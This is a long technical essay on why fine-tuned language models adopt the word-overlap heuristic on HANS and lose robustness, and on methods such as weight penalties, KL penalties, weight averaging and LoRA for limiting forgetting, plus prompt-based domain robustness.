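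One of Kavumba and colleagues' results is too strange to rely on. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on MNLI hypotheses without the premises, and it scored 90.1%, whereas a much simpler model had scored 53.9% in an earlier experiment of this kind. Many MNLI hypotheses contain clues to their labels, but 90.1% is higher than the 84.6% that Devlin and colleagues' smaller BERT scored with both sentences. On SNLI, the hypothesis-only score rose only from 67% to 71.9%. Kavumba and colleagues don't explain the jump on MNLI, and an error such as leaving the premises in the input could produce it. They used this classifier to divide MNLI into examples with and without cues, so the 31-point gap they report between the two groups is unreliable too, but their HANS results don't depend on the classifier.

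### Lost knowledge or a shifted threshold?

A model can do worse on HANS without losing any information. Suppose its score for each pair is the logit for "Yes" minus the higher of the logits for "Maybe" and "No". It answers "entailment" if the score is above zero. Here are invented scores for eight HANS pairs, before and after training adds 2.5 to each:

| | Entailment pairs | Non-entailment pairs | Accuracy |
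|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.8, −0.3, −1.0, −2.0 | 75% |
| After | 4.5, 3.5, 3.0, 2.0 | 3.3, 2.2, 1.5, 0.5 | 50% |

After training, the model predicts "entailment" for every pair, and its accuracy falls to 50%. But it still ranks the pairs in the same order, so moving the threshold from 0 to 2.5 would restore the original accuracy.

A general habit of answering "Yes" can't explain the real results, because it would have ruined MNLI accuracy, which rose to 84.3%. The shift toward "Yes" must mainly affect pairs with high overlap, and such a shift is the word-overlap heuristic. Every HANS pair has high overlap, so giving more weight to overlap raises the scores of all HANS pairs by a similar amount. The threshold objection therefore casts doubt only on the claim that training destroyed what the model had learned about sentence structure, and doesn't show that the model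 avoids the heuristic.

One could test that claim by measuring the area under the ROC curve (AUC) before and after fine-tuning. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen entailment pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-entailment pair. It is 50% for a random ordering and doesn't depend on the threshold. In the example above, entailment pairs score higher in 13 of the 16 comparisons both before and after, so the AUC stays at 81%. If the AUC on HANS held steady while accuracy fell, the problem would be the threshold. If it fell towards 50%, the model's output would have lost the information about which pairs are entailment. It would be best to measure the AUC separately for each HANS sentence pattern, because a model might handle some well and others not at all.

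Kavumba and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the accuracy possible with a better threshold. Their MNLI-trained model answered "entailment" for 98.7% of the entailment pairs and 92.6% of the others. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the best threshold would give about 65% accuracy. That is slightly higher than Utama and colleagues' zero-shot score of 62.6%, so fine-tuning may have preserved the model's ranking of the pairs. But the assumption about bell curves could easily be wrong. A model that handled one sentence pattern well and failed on the others could produce the same overall rates, and a new threshold would help it much less. McCoy and colleagues' BERT was uneven in this way, with 39% accuracy on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object.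 The zero-shot model might also improve with a better threshold.

Zhang and colleagues measured performance on PAWS with the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A random ranking would score about 31.3% on PAWS-QQP, the share of pairs that are paraphrases. BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 35.1%, so its ranking was barely better than random and no threshold would have fixed it. After further training on PAWS examples, it scored 83.1%. The 35.1% score is evidence against the threshold explanation for that model, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning destroyed a good ranking, because there is no score from before fine-tuning. The model also had a classifier head and trained on the full QQP dataset, so a few-shot prompted model might behave differently.

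Even a random ranking wouldn't prove that the network had lost the information, which might remain in the internal layers without affecting the answer. McCoy and colleagues favoured this kind of explanation for BERT. In earlier tests, BERT had been good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. They thought fine-tuning on MNLI, which is small compared with the pretraining text, was unlikely to have changed that ability much. They believed MNLI had failed to teach the model how to apply the information to inference.

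Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a feature such as word overlap from a network's internal representations. A probe shows what information is available to the model, but not whether the model uses it. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), Mendelson and Belinkov found that such features could be easier to extract from models trained not to rely on them.

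Utama and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by keeping the weights close to their pretrained values. This could work by preserving information or by limiting how much the model relies on overlap, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either.

### Too few counterexamples

Utama and colleagues attribute the heuristic to training data with few or no counterexamples. The 261 MNLI pairs that break the word-overlap rule make up 0.07% of the 392,702 training examples. Counterexamples to the narrower versions of the rule are even rarer. McCoy and colleagues found 1,274 pairs that fit the subsequence heuristic and 72 that break it. For the constituent heuristic, they found 1,004 that fit and 58 that break it. QQP has a similar imbalance. Zhang and colleagues found about 1,000 pairs with exactly the same words, and 20% of them were not paraphrases.

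A few-shot sample may contain no counterexamples to the heuristic. A random MNLI sample with 512 examples per class would contain, on average, about one pair that breaks the heuristic and eight that fit it. With 16 per class, the averages would be 0.03 and 0.26, so most samples would contain neither kind.

Kavumba and colleagues' model therefore probably didn't learn the heuristic from pairs with complete overlap. It may have learned it from partial overlap, if the entailment pairs in its sample tended to share more words than the other pairs. Or pretraining may have already inclined it to answer "Yes" to similar sentences, and fine-tuning strengthened this tendency.

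Adding counterexamples to the training data helps a lot. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples to MNLI, built from the same 30 sentence patterns as HANS, and BERT then did very well on HANS. Its MNLI accuracy hardly changed (84.4% with the new examples, 84.1% without). BERT also did better on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparisons, especially the short ones, although these use different sentence patterns and vocabulary.

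But the model didn't always learn the general lesson. One experiment left out passive sentences that entail the hypothesis but kept those that don't. BERT then got 0% of the entailing passives right, probably because it had learned that passives mean "non-entailment". A later method, from *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020), had a more modest effect, raising BERT's HANS accuracy from 57% to 65% and leaving its MNLI accuracy at 84%. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) gives these figures alongside its own experiments.

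### Why overlap is easy to learn

A shortage of counterexamples only partly explains why a model would rely on word overlap rather than sentence structure, because structure also predicts the labels in the training data, and more reliably. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that which feature a model relies on depends on how often the training data contradict the shortcut and how easily the model can extract each feature.

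To measure how easily a model can extract a feature, they trained a classifier to detect it and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels with the classifier's help. The number is small if the classifier becomes accurate with little data. This measure is better than accuracy alone because a classifier may eventually detect two features equally well but need far more data for one of them.

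They first tried this with a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the sequence contained a 2. In one version, the correct rule was whether it contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect as a 2. The network learned to ignore the 2 when only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. In another version, the correct rule was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took about 1,000 times as many bits. The network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

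Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and other models on 20 sets of template-based English sentences. The task was to identify grammatical sentences, and the shortcuts included sentence length and the presence of certain words. They again found that a model needed fewer counterexamples when the correct feature was easier to extract. They caution that this is a correlation and that they haven't shown that making a feature easier to extract would cause a model to use it.

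NLI seems difficult on both counts. Only 0.07% of MNLI examples contradict the overlap rule, a smaller share than in the experiment where the easiest correct rule won. BERT does have useful information about structure, since other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from its representations with over 90% accuracy. But matching words is probably easier than comparing the roles of the people in two sentences.

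*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which image models also showed this preference, relying on a less predictive feature because it had a simpler relationship to the label. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar preference when language models learn from rewards.

For NLI, the aim is to stop word overlap from outweighing sentence structure. A model should still use overlap, because comparing words is a normal part of judging whether one sentence entails another. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts overlap with irrelevant cues such as "!!" in a review. In its experiments on artificial data, features that a model needs for the task remained easy to extract even when they had no overall correlation with the label.

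### A model with two weights

A tiny model with two input numbers can show how this happens. The structure number is 1 if the grammar supports entailment and −1 if it doesn't. The overlap number is 2 if the sentences share many words and −2 if they share few. Overlap has larger values because it is easier to extract. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and predicts "entailment" if the total is positive.

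Suppose pretraining has left a weight of 1 on structure and 0 on overlap. The training data contain two kinds of example, written as (structure, overlap): (1, 2), labelled entailment, and (−1, −2), labelled non-entailment. The model already gets both right, with scores of 1 and −1. But the usual training loss keeps falling as these scores move further from zero, so training continues to change the weights.

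Each step adds a small multiple of the input to the weights for an entailment example and subtracts one for a non-entailment example. Adding a multiple of (1, 2) has the same effect as subtracting that multiple of (−1, −2), so both kinds of example move the weights in the same direction. If the total change is (*d*, 2*d*), the weights become 1 + *d* for structure and 2*d* for overlap.

The sentences about the cat and the mouse would be (−1, 2), because they share all their words but the grammar doesn't support entailment. Their score is:

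−1 × (1 + *d*) + 2 × 2*d* = −1 + 3*d*

The model gets this pair right at first, but its answer flips to "entailment" once *d* is greater than 1/3:

| *d* | Structure weight | Overlap weight | Score for (1, 2) | Score for (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.4 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The weight on structure never falls and doubles by the time *d* reaches 1, but the weight on overlap grows twice as fast and applies to a larger number. The model now gets the counterexample wrong, even though it has not lost its original knowledge.

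The two high-overlap pairs also stay in the right order, so a threshold of 4 would separate them when *d* is 1. Raising the threshold wouldn't repair the model in general, though. A low-overlap pair whose grammar supports entailment, (1, −2), would score −2, so the model already gets it wrong with a threshold of 0 and would still get it wrong with a higher one.

The result depends on the size of the overlap number. If it were 1 instead of 2, the counterexample's score would be −(1 + *d*) + *d*, which is always −1, so the model would get it right even without counterexamples in the training data.

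Fine-tuning a real network can also change its features, so it might still damage the information they carry about structure. The example shows only that accuracy on challenge sets can fall without such damage.

### Does longer training help?

Utama and colleagues varied the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and got similar results. They concluded that the heuristic probably depends more on the number of training examples than on the number of steps.

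An observation by Min and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for three epochs, the usual choice in earlier work, and it averaged 52% on HANS over ten runs. It answered "entailment" for about 95% of the pairs. They mention in an appendix that training for more than ten epochs significantly improved HANS accuracy, but give no figures.

One possible explanation is that extra epochs help only if the training data contain enough counterexamples. As a model becomes confident about ordinary examples, they affect its weights less and less, while examples it gets wrong still have a strong effect. In the two-weight model, when *d* is 1, a counterexample has about 360 times as much effect as an ordinary example. MNLI has about 1,500 training examples for every counterexample, so the ordinary examples would still have more total effect at that point, but not by the time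 *d* reached about 1.3.

The full MNLI dataset has 261 counterexamples that a model could learn from in this way. Utama and colleagues' training sets would usually have had none, or perhaps one or two that the model could just memorise, so repeating the data might not have helped.

The two experiments also differ in other ways that could explain the results. Utama and colleagues used RoBERTa-large with a prompt, and Min and colleagues used a smaller BERT with a classifier head. A direct test would be to train one model while varying the number of epochs and the number of counterexamples separately.

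## Does pulling the weights toward the pretrained model restore robustness?

Pulling the weights toward the pretrained model restores some of the lost robustness. Utama and colleagues repeated their few-shot fine-tuning with a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. With 512 examples per class, the penalty undid about two-thirds of the drop on HANS and about a third of the drops on PAWS and the Scramble Test. It lowered scores on ordinary test data by 0.5 to 1.6 points. They viewed the loss of robustness as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while learning a new task.

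### Deriving the penalty

The penalty is a simplified form of elastic weight consolidation, a method from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) for training a network on one task after another. It keeps the weights that matter most for the old task close to their old values and lets the others change more freely.

Ideally, training would keep minimising the loss on the old data along with the loss on the new data. For a language model, the old data are the pretraining text, which is often unavailable or too large to reuse. Elastic weight consolidation instead approximates the old loss near the old weights, θ*. Earlier training has roughly minimised that loss, so its slope at θ* is about zero and its curvature determines how fast it rises:

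old loss(θ) ≈ constant + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure the curvature. It has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 10¹⁷ entries for RoBERTa-large, so the method keeps only the entries that pair each weight with itself. It estimates these from the weight's Fisher information, F, which is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the old data with respect to that weight. F is large if a small change to the weight has a big effect on the model's probabilities. The penalty is then:

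(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

λ sets the overall strength, and the sum runs over all the weights. Suppose one weight has a Fisher information of 10 and another has 0.1. Moving each by 0.1 adds 0.05λ to the loss for the first and 0.0005λ for the second.

Estimating F doesn't take much data. In experiments with small images, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 samples were enough. But the samples have to come from the old task. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, removed this requirement by assuming that F doesn't depend on the weight, which lets one constant replace all the separate values. λ can absorb that constant, which gives the loss that Utama and colleagues used:

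total loss = α × L_FT + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_FT is the usual loss on the labelled examples, and α balances the two parts.

The two-weight example from the previous section shows how an equal penalty on all weights can leave a model relying on the overlap shortcut. The overlap number was twice as large as the structure number, so the overlap weight has four times the Fisher information. Suppose training must raise the score of an ordinary entailment example from 1 to 6. Under the equal penalty, the weights that do this with the smallest penalty are 2 on structure and 2 on overlap, and the model gets the cat and mouse pair wrong. Under the Fisher-scaled penalty, they are 3.5 on structure and 1.25 on overlap, and the model gets the pair right. The equal penalty can still help by keeping the total change small, but it doesn't steer training away from the shortcut.

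### How RecAdam applies the penalty

Chen and colleagues built the penalty into a training algorithm called RecAdam, which changes α as training proceeds:

α(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (t − t₀)))

Here t is the training step, t₀ is the step at which α reaches 0.5, and k controls how quickly α rises. Utama and colleagues set k to 0.01 and t₀ to 60% of the total steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, α would start at 0.002 and end at 0.98, so the penalty would have little effect by the end. In a run of 200 steps, α would rise only from 0.23 to 0.69.

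RecAdam also keeps the penalty separate from the rest of the update. Adam, the standard algorithm it modifies, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Dividing the penalty in the same way would weaken it for weights with large gradients, so RecAdam adds it after the division, and it pulls every weight back at the same rate. Utama and colleagues used a λ of 5,000 and a learning rate of 0.00001. With those values, a plain gradient step on the full penalty would move each weight 5% of the way back to its pretrained value.

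RecAdam's schedule also multiplies the part of each step that comes from the labelled examples by α, which averages about 0.4 over the 1,000-step run. Some of the benefit might therefore come from these smaller updates rather than from the penalty. Training for less time doesn't seem to be enough, though, because in ordinary fine-tuning Utama and colleagues saw accuracy on the HANS non-entailment pairs fall in the first few epochs and then level off.

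Chen and colleagues tested RecAdam only on in-distribution data, where it raised BERT's average on eight GLUE tasks from 83.2 to 84.3. Most of the gain came from tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples. They measured forgetting by the distance between the new and the pretrained weights, which the penalty reduces by design. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the model keeps any particular ability, such as using word order.

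### How much robustness comes back

Utama and colleagues compared the penalty with freezing the word embeddings and the first 6, 12 or 18 of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers. These are the results with 512 examples per class (F1 for QQP and PAWS, accuracy for the others):

| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
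| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| 6 layers frozen | 84.2 | 52.9 | 82.1 | 32.7 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
| 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 | 87.1 | 50.5 |
| 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |

The share of the loss that the penalty recovered is its gain over ordinary fine-tuning, divided by the amount that ordinary fine-tuning had lost:

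- HANS: 5.4 ÷ 7.8 = 69%
- PAWS: 7.5 ÷ 22.2 = 34%
- Scramble Test: 5.3 ÷ 14.6 = 36%

The gains in points are similar on all three. HANS has the largest share mainly because accuracy had less room to fall there. Scores of 60.2% on HANS and 55.4% on the Scramble Test are still poor, since guessing gives 50%.

Freezing 18 layers did slightly better than the penalty on HANS but lowered MNLI accuracy by 7.8 points, compared with 1.6 for the penalty. It also lowered accuracy on the Scramble Test to 45.3%, which is worse than guessing. Freezing 6 or 12 layers reduced accuracy on ordinary data only a little, but it helped only on PAWS. Freezing fixes some weights but lets the rest move any distance, and the top half of the network seems to be enough to learn the heuristic.

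Freezing 12 layers lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.8 points without any gain on HANS. This is also evidence that the penalty doesn't improve HANS performance simply by making the model learn MNLI less well. A stronger test would compare the penalised model with an unpenalised one trained on few enough examples to match its MNLI accuracy.

The penalty's advantage was largest with medium-sized training sets (around 32 examples per class) and on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. With very few examples, ordinary fine-tuning has probably done less damage, so there is less to restore. The schedule might also contribute, because with a fixed number of epochs, a larger training set means more steps, so α gets closer to 1 and the penalty fades further before training ends.

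### Penalising changes in the output

Another option is to penalise changes in the model's predictions and let the weights move as they like. The usual measure is the KL divergence between two sets of probabilities, *p* and *q*:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the pretrained model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.4, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With the fine-tuned model as *p*, the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.5) + 0.1 × log(0.25), or about 0.23. Swapping the models gives 0.31, so the direction matters.

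This penalty is closely related to elastic weight consolidation. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) shows that for small changes in the weights, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the squared distance scaled by the Fisher information. The penalty therefore restores the scaling that Chen and colleagues dropped, and it requires only the pretrained model and some text.

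Riemer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text, with 1,000 examples each. They measured forgetting as the average drop on six general benchmarks and learning as the gain in similarity to the reference answers:

| Strength of KL penalty | Forgetting (points) | Learning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
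| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The weakest penalty nearly halved forgetting without reducing learning. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary web passages cut forgetting further, to 2.8 points, with learning at 2.6.

The choice of text for the comparison also matters. Riemer and colleagues compared the two models' outputs on the new task's own examples. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes a penalty for BERT that compares them on 100 random sentences from Wikipedia and books at each update. Using only the task's own examples can fail for NLI. In the two-weight example, weights of 2 and 2 give exactly the same outputs on the training data as weights of 3.5 and 1.25, but only the first pair follows the shortcut. A KL penalty on those data would be the same for both pairs. To separate them, it would need some inputs on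 which overlap and structure disagree.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, let fine-tuning run as usual and then averaged the result with the original model:

final weights = (1 − *m*) × pretrained weights + *m* × fine-tuned weights

They called the method WiSE-FT and recommended *m* = 0.5 as a default. Averaging two separately trained networks usually gives a useless one, because weights in the same position serve different functions in the two networks. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, and accuracy stays high all along the line between the two models.

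Researchers tested averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models on CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to captions. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered average accuracy on five shifted test sets, which include sketches and unusual photographs, from 73.4% to 68.6%. The averaged model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, higher than both the pretrained and fine-tuned models on each measure.

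Wortsman and colleagues also tried the equally scaled penalty that Utama and colleagues used. It did not match the best results from averaging at any strength. Averaging is also easier to tune, because trying a new value of *m* requires no training.

These results are for image classification only. Prompt-based fine-tuning meets the method's main requirement, because the pretrained model can already do the task with the same weights. A new classifier head has no pretrained version to average with. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied WiSE-FT to language models that solve mathematics problems, but to keep their answers varied while preserving accuracy rather than to make them resist shortcuts.

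### Low-rank updates

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and a rank of 16, the thin matrices have 32,768 weights in total, about 3% as many as the original.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. LoRA learned substantially less at the usual ranks but kept more of the model's other abilities. It also reduced forgetting more than weight decay and dropout, two common ways to limit overfitting.

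LoRA doesn't guarantee that a model's weights stay close to their pretrained values, because the product of the thin matrices can change every entry of the original matrix by any amount. Riemer and colleagues' models lost 15.4 points without a KL penalty, even though they used LoRA to train fewer than 0.5% as many weights as the base model has. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a curvature-based penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting.

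*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares several of these protections on four language models. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B after training on invented news stories, with accuracy on questions about the stories and on hard mathematics problems:

| Method | New facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 49.9 |
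| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9 | 24.5 |
| With KL penalty | 40.1 | 27.6 |
| With LoRA | 35.6 | 43.5 |
| Ordinary, lower learning rate | 36.3 | 45.2 |

The KL penalty barely helped here, although the same nominal strength of 0.1 eliminated forgetting in Riemer and colleagues' experiments. On the 3-billion-weight version of the model, the penalty preserved almost all of the mathematics score but lowered the score on the new facts by seven points. LoRA did no better than ordinary fine-tuning with smaller steps. Any test of a protection method should include that baseline, which Utama and colleagues' comparison omitted.

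### Does forgetting follow distance in weights or in outputs?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning on written answers or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting.

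To find out why, they used a small network that they could train many times. They pretrained it on images of digits and of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. The digit task was to tell odd from even, and the network could answer with any digit of the right kind. Many different output distributions were therefore equally correct. For each candidate measurement, they fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explained:

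| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, pretrained model as *p* | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, fine-tuned model as *p* | 0.93 |
| Weight change, squared and scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest stretch (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

For the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. The researchers also calculated which correct labels would change the small network's outputs least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlations, because the researchers deliberately changed how far the outputs moved and forgetting changed as well.

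*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to offer a related explanation. Even if every training label is correct, learning to prefer one correct wording over another can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers. This shift is less likely in prompt-based fine-tuning with a single label word per class, because each example has only one acceptable answer. For the same reason, choosing the closest of many correct answers, which seems to be how reinforcement learning limits forgetting, would help less.

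*MixSD* (2026) also finds that the size of the weight change is a poor predictor of forgetting. Its experiments trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on invented facts and compared about 40 checkpoints of each. Squared weight distance correlated with forgetting at 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 for the three sizes. A second measure, how closely the change aligned with directions of high Fisher information regardless of its size, correlated at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57. This measure had some advantage because the Fisher estimates came from the same benchmarks used to measure forgetting. Still, the comparison suggests that the Fisher scaling Chen and colleagues removed carries useful information.

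Other results are less clear-cut. In one comparison, *RAFT* (2026), a training method unrelated to the benchmark of that name, left the weights 13% closer to the original than ordinary fine-tuning did and caused less forgetting. The link between output distance and forgetting also has exceptions. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that forgetting rose with KL divergence in training driven by random changes to the weights, but found no such link for a common form of reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) argues that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting and that damage to the network's internal circuits may explain part of it.

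Output distance looks like the better predictor of forgetting, but these experiments measured forgetting as lost accuracy on other tasks. HANS is a harder case because it has the same task as MNLI, and a model can change its answers on HANS while its outputs on MNLI stay the same. A direct test would fine-tune the same prompted model separately with the equal penalty, a Fisher-scaled penalty, a KL penalty and weight averaging, then compare HANS scores at equal MNLI accuracy.

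### Keeping the pretrained model's errors

All these methods try to preserve the pretrained model, including its mistakes. Even if they restored all the accuracy that RoBERTa-large lost on HANS, it would still score well below the 76% that crowdworkers averaged. Weaker models have less worth preserving. Utama and colleagues found that the smaller BERT scored 49.9% on the Scramble Test before fine-tuning and 42.6% after, so undoing all the damage would only return it to chance accuracy.

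CLIP's averaged weights beat the original model on shifted images, so the zero-shot score isn't a strict ceiling. But the penalty doesn't distinguish the pretrained model's good tendencies from its bad ones. Wortsman and colleagues warn that their method may carry over harms from the pretrained model, such as social biases. If a pretrained model tends to answer "Yes" to similar sentences, a penalty will help preserve that tendency, whereas counterexamples in the training data can correct it.

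## Does prompt-based fine-tuning help when the text comes from a new domain?

Prompt-based fine-tuning sometimes helps on text from a new domain. Liu and colleagues found that prompts made BERT more robust in some tests, but that the advantage shrank with more training data. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) found a gain of about two points on sentiment tasks with 1,000 training examples. Researchers disagree about whether models are more robust without any fine-tuning.

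### Comparing the methods at equal accuracy

A prompted model may do better on a new domain simply because it is better at the task. Liu and colleagues therefore compared BERT-base (the smaller BERT) with a prompt to BERT-base with a classifier head at equal in-distribution accuracy. They used the curves described earlier, which plot out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy.

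The curves let us compare the methods at accuracies that no trained model hit exactly. Suppose a prompted model scores 60% in-distribution and 55% on the new domain after 50 examples, and 70% and 63% after 200. Interpolating between these points, we estimate that a prompted model with 65% in-distribution accuracy should score about 59% on the new domain. If a model with a classifier head needs 400 examples to reach 65% in-distribution and then scores 57% on the new domain, the prompted model is about two points more robust at that accuracy.

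Liu and colleagues summarised each comparison as an average over all the accuracies that both methods reached:

average robustness gap = area between the two curves ÷ width of the shared accuracy range

A positive average can come entirely from the low-accuracy end of the curves, where the training sets are small.

They chose the learning rate, batch size and other settings separately for each training-set size, using in-distribution accuracy. Settings that suit 10,000 examples may work poorly for 100, and a badly tuned classifier head would make prompts look better than they are.

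For NLI, they trained on MNLI or SNLI and tested on the other, on MedNLI (medical text) and on HANS. For sentiment, they trained on SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews) or IMDb (full film reviews) and tested on the other and on Amazon reviews of films and television.

### The advantage fades with more data

Prompts improved robustness in some of these tests, but the two methods gave similar results with larger training sets. For models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, prompts didn't improve robustness even with little data. They did reduce the number of examples BERT needed to reach a given accuracy on MNLI.

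Prompting can help a model learn from fewer examples without making it more robust, as results on HANS show. A prompted model trained on 192 SNLI examples and a classifier head trained on 500 both scored about 68% on SNLI, and both did little better than guessing on HANS. Liu and colleagues concluded that the prompted model had learned the same heuristics from less data. This fits Utama and colleagues' finding that few-shot training brings back the word-overlap heuristic.

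Liu and colleagues also varied the model's size and the amount and source of its pretraining text. Across 75 comparisons, including those with prompts, the model that needed fewer examples was more robust in 28, equally robust in 32 and less robust in 15.

What helps seems to depend on how the new domain differs from the old one. SciBERT, a BERT model pretrained on scientific papers, needed more MNLI examples than ordinary BERT to reach the same accuracy, but it was more robust on medical text. The main difficulty in moving from SST-2 to IMDb was length, since the average example grows from 20 tokens to about 273. Larger BERT models learned SST-2 from fewer examples but were hardly any better on the long reviews. A prompt gives a model a better starting point for the task, but it doesn't add medical vocabulary or training on long texts.

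### Are zero-shot models more robust?

If fine-tuning teaches a model patterns that hold only in one dataset, skipping fine-tuning should avoid the problem. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, makes this argument for images. Compared with existing ImageNet models, zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted test sets by up to 75%.

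Liu and colleagues didn't find this advantage when they moved from MNLI to SNLI. Zero-shot BERT and zero-shot GPT-3 both fell on the same trend line as the fine-tuned BERT models, so a zero-shot model scored about as well on SNLI as a fine-tuned model with the same MNLI accuracy would. Zero-shot prompting did much better on HANS than fine-tuning on SNLI did, but its accuracy on SNLI itself was only slightly better than guessing.

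Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested over 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 other question-answering datasets. Zero-shot models and models using in-context learning did much better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with similar SQuAD scores. Few-shot fine-tuning also produced more robust models when it used prompts than when it added a new output layer to pick out the answer in the passage.

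In both studies, more training data reduced the advantage of prompts. Awadalla and colleagues found that the effective robustness of prompted GPT-style models fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024. The results conflict on whether zero-shot models start with an advantage, and the experiments are too different to settle the question. Liu and colleagues measured classification accuracy on one pair of datasets at a time, mostly with BERT-base. Awadalla and colleagues measured the overlap between generated and correct answers, averaged it over 15 datasets, and included many left-to-right models.

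SearchQA, which uses questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was an exception to that average. Most zero-shot models had no advantage on it, although GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT did. Higher effective robustness also does not necessarily mean better answers. The best fine-tuned model did about as well on the 15 other datasets as the best model using in-context learning, and it was more than ten points ahead on SQuAD.

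Another problem is that a zero-shot model has no in-distribution test in the usual sense. SQuAD is in-distribution for a model trained on it but may not be for one that wasn't. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect in image models by comparing models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the test set came from YFCC. Each group benefited from scoring low on the test drawn from the other group's training data, because a low score there reduces the accuracy expected on the shifted data.

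Their solution was to predict shifted accuracy from both tests at once:

log-odds of expected shifted accuracy = *w*₁ × log-odds of accuracy on test 1 + *w*₂ × log-odds of accuracy on test 2 + *b*

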